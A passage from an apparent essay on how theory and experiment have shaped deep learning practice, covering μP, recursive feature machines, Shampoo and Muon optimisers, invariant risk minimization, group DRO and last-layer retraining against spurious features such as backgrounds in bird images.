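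They also found no significant benefit from giving the embedding layer its own step size. This is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result, although the two groups' models had different architectures. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that fitted formulas may fail outside the range of the data and that finding them takes a lot of computation. μP has a comparable difficulty, because someone must work out the rules for each new architecture. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a common variant of attention in *GQA-μP*. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that Lingle confirmed in extensive experiments that transfer works, but found it sensitive to the architecture.

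*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a notable achievement of deep learning theory. That is fair, since the theory led to a method that people use, even if the method works partly for reasons outside the theory. But μP only ensures that features change at a reasonable rate, and it would do so equally well if a classifier were learning the wrong features, such as ones that recognise lakes.

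### From an empirical law to an algorithm

The neural feature ansatz, which relates a trained network's first-layer weights to the gradients of its output, has also led to an algorithm. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to give kernel methods, which normally rely on fixed features, a way to learn them. The result is called a *recursive feature machine*, and it works as follows:

1. Start with a matrix M that gives every input coordinate equal importance.
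2. Fit a predictor f(x) = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The kernel K(x, xᵢ) gets smaller as the distance √((x − xᵢ)ᵀM(x − xᵢ)) grows. Finding the coefficients aᵢ only requires solving a set of linear equations.
3. At each training example, calculate the gradient ∇f, which shows how the prediction would change if each coordinate changed a little. Replace M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ.
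4. Return to step 2 with the new M, and stop after a few rounds.

The method doesn't use backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of weight gradients in ordinary training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported state-of-the-art accuracy on tabular data, such as spreadsheets of measurements. The method is harder to use on large image collections, because a standard kernel method compares every pair of training examples, and a million examples would require a trillion comparisons.

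They also argued that the ansatz helps to explain why networks learn spurious features and are biased toward simple ones. In the bird example, suppose the first fitted predictor changes five times as fast with the background as with the bill. The new M gives the background 25 times as much weight as the bill. The distance includes a square root, so a difference in background counts five times as much as an equal difference in the bill. The next predictor will tend to depend on the background even more, so early reliance on a shortcut can reinforce itself.

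Researchers can also inspect M directly, and large entries for the pixels around the bird would be a useful warning. But M shows what the predictor depends on without distinguishing core features from shortcuts, so someone would still have to recognise that the lake is a shortcut.

Theory played a different role here than in μP. The researchers noticed a regularity in trained networks and built an algorithm on it, although the regularity is still not fully explained.

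### Optimisers

The history of optimisers is more mixed. Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced an optimiser called Shampoo in 2018, with a mathematical guarantee for convex problems. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the guarantee does not cover them. For a layer whose gradient is the matrix G, Shampoo adds up GGᵀ over past steps to get a matrix A and GᵀG to get a matrix B, then updates the weights in proportion to

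A^(−1/4) G B^(−1/4)

If the sums include only the current gradient G, the update simplifies to UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of G and S contains the strengths of the patterns. This is essentially Muon's equal-strength update, although Muon applies it to a running average of gradients.

A theoretical argument supports making the strengths equal. Suppose we limit how much an update can change the layer's output for any input of a given size. Among all updates within that limit, −UVᵀ initially lowers the loss fastest. For example, suppose the gradient has one pattern of strength 10 and 100 patterns of strength 1. An ordinary gradient step that moves the strong pattern by one unit moves each weak one by 0.1, so it lowers the loss at a rate of 10 + 100 × 0.1 = 20. The Muon update moves every pattern by one unit, so it lowers the loss at a rate of 10 + 100 = 110.

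But this argument considers only one very small step, leaves out noise and the curvature of the loss, and assumes that the limit on the output is the right one to impose. Simon and colleagues list Shampoo and Muon among theoretically motivated optimisers, but they consider it an open question why Adam and Muon consistently outperform SGD on large language models. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may keep the alignment between updates and inputs low and steady throughout training. This could explain why it needs a gradual start less, but they did not test it. None of this would help a developer decide whether to use Muon on data with a shortcut, where it can do better or worse than SGD depending on the shortcut's strength.

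Theory has also improved rules that people first found by experiment. One such rule is that when the batch size for SGD is multiplied by four, the step size should be too. Simon and colleagues describe how theorists explained this rule by treating SGD as an approximation to a random process in continuous time. Malladi and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to optimisers such as Adam and concluded that the step size should grow with the square root of the batch size, so Adam's step size should only double when the batch is four times as large.

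### Training for features that hold everywhere

Researchers have also designed training methods to avoid brittle features. One is *invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019. It is based on the causal principle that if training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, the link between a core feature and the label should be the same in all of them, while the strength of a shortcut may vary.

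Suppose photographs of birds come from two countries. The bill indicates the right label 85% of the time in both, while the background does so 90% of the time in one country and 80% in the other. The bill's best contribution to the classifier's score is log(0.85/0.15) = 1.7 in both countries, while the background's is 2.2 in the first and 1.4 in the second. Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation on which the same last layer is best in every environment, here each country, which means keeping the bill and discarding the background.

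The practical version adds a penalty to the loss for each environment:

L_e(f) + λ·(∂L_e(w·f)/∂w)², evaluated at w = 1

Here L_e is the loss in environment e, f is the network's output, w is a multiplier on that output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss. A classifier that gave the background a contribution of 1.8 would be penalized in both countries, because a larger output would reduce the loss in one and a smaller output would reduce it in the other.

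Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test set and the new method about 67%. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a classifier that ignored colour could score at most 75%.

If the background were 90% reliable in both countries, however, the method would have no basis for rejecting it. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) showed that even in a simple linear model, the method can fail unless there are more environments than dimensions of shortcut features. Few developers could check this condition, because they would need to know how many shortcuts their data contain.

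*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, requires someone to label the groups. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, such as waterbirds on land, instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds partly to test it. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60% under ordinary training to 77%. Large networks can memorise every training example, which brings the loss close to zero for every group and leaves little for the method to improve. With a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 21% for ordinary training and 85% for group DRO. The objective follows directly from the goal of protecting the worst group, but Sagawa and colleagues found by experiment that it also needed the penalty.

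*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) compared many such methods across seven image datasets, giving each the same amount of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who wrote the paper, had both worked on invariant risk minimization. None of the methods in their original comparison beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Some of the gains in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

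This result is compatible with the improvement on Waterbirds, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mostly studied changes such as the one from photographs to sketches, and measured average accuracy rather than accuracy on a labelled minority group. In 2025, Achara and colleagues still described growing evidence that gains from methods like these may not hold under a real distribution shift, but they were reviewing earlier work and did not test this themselves.

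### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) reported a simpler remedy in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network as usual, kept its features fixed, and fitted a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from about 75% to about 93%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels, had reached about 91%.

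The two-weight classifier shows why this can work. If the background agrees with the label only half the time, the first update to the background's weight is proportional to 5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 instead of 4, while the update to the bill's weight is unchanged. The new last layer can therefore use the bill without retraining the rest of the network, because the ordinary network had already represented the core feature but given it too little weight.

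No theory of representations predicted this, but the experiment changed what such a theory has to explain. In cases like Waterbirds, the main question is now why the network's last layer made so little use of what the network had learned about birds, rather than why the network failed to learn about them.

The remedy can't add a feature that the network never learned. Networks trained on Waterbirds usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so their bird features may come largely from that earlier training. In a follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), Izmailov and colleagues found that the quality of the features depended greatly on the architecture and the pretraining, and that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from specialised methods. A hospital with an unusual kind of scan may have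 no pretrained network with suitable features, and it would also need to know what the shortcut is to assemble a balanced set.

The optimiser used in the original training can also matter. Vasudeva and colleagues got better results from retraining the last layer when they had first trained the network with Adam instead of SGD. If a comparison changed both the optimiser and the method, the gain from Adam could easily be mistaken for an effect of the new method.

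### The case for trial and error

Sceptics argue that most progress has come from larger models, more data and repeated experiments. Simon and colleagues concede much of this. They attribute much of the last decade's progress to researchers organising their work around shared benchmarks. They also note that convolutional networks and transformers, two very different kinds of image network, perform about equally well given the same computing power, data and training methods. The comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also supports the sceptics, since careful tuning achieved about as much as methods based on a principle.

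If most of the effort goes into experiments, most of the successes will come from experiments too, so we can't infer from this history what theory could have added. But that is not evidence that more theory would have done better. Problems on which people tried both approaches are more informative. In setting step sizes, theory gave developers a usable rule, but Zhou and colleagues later did better with a fitted formula. In training networks to avoid shortcuts, an appealing principle greatly improved results on coloured digits but helped little on more realistic images.

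Trial and error also depends on having a reliable score. Anyone comparing two step sizes for a language model can train with both and see which gives the lower loss. Comparing two methods for avoiding unknown shortcuts is harder, because ordinary test data contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz faced this problem when choosing each method's settings without data from the test environment. They concluded that a method of this kind is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings.
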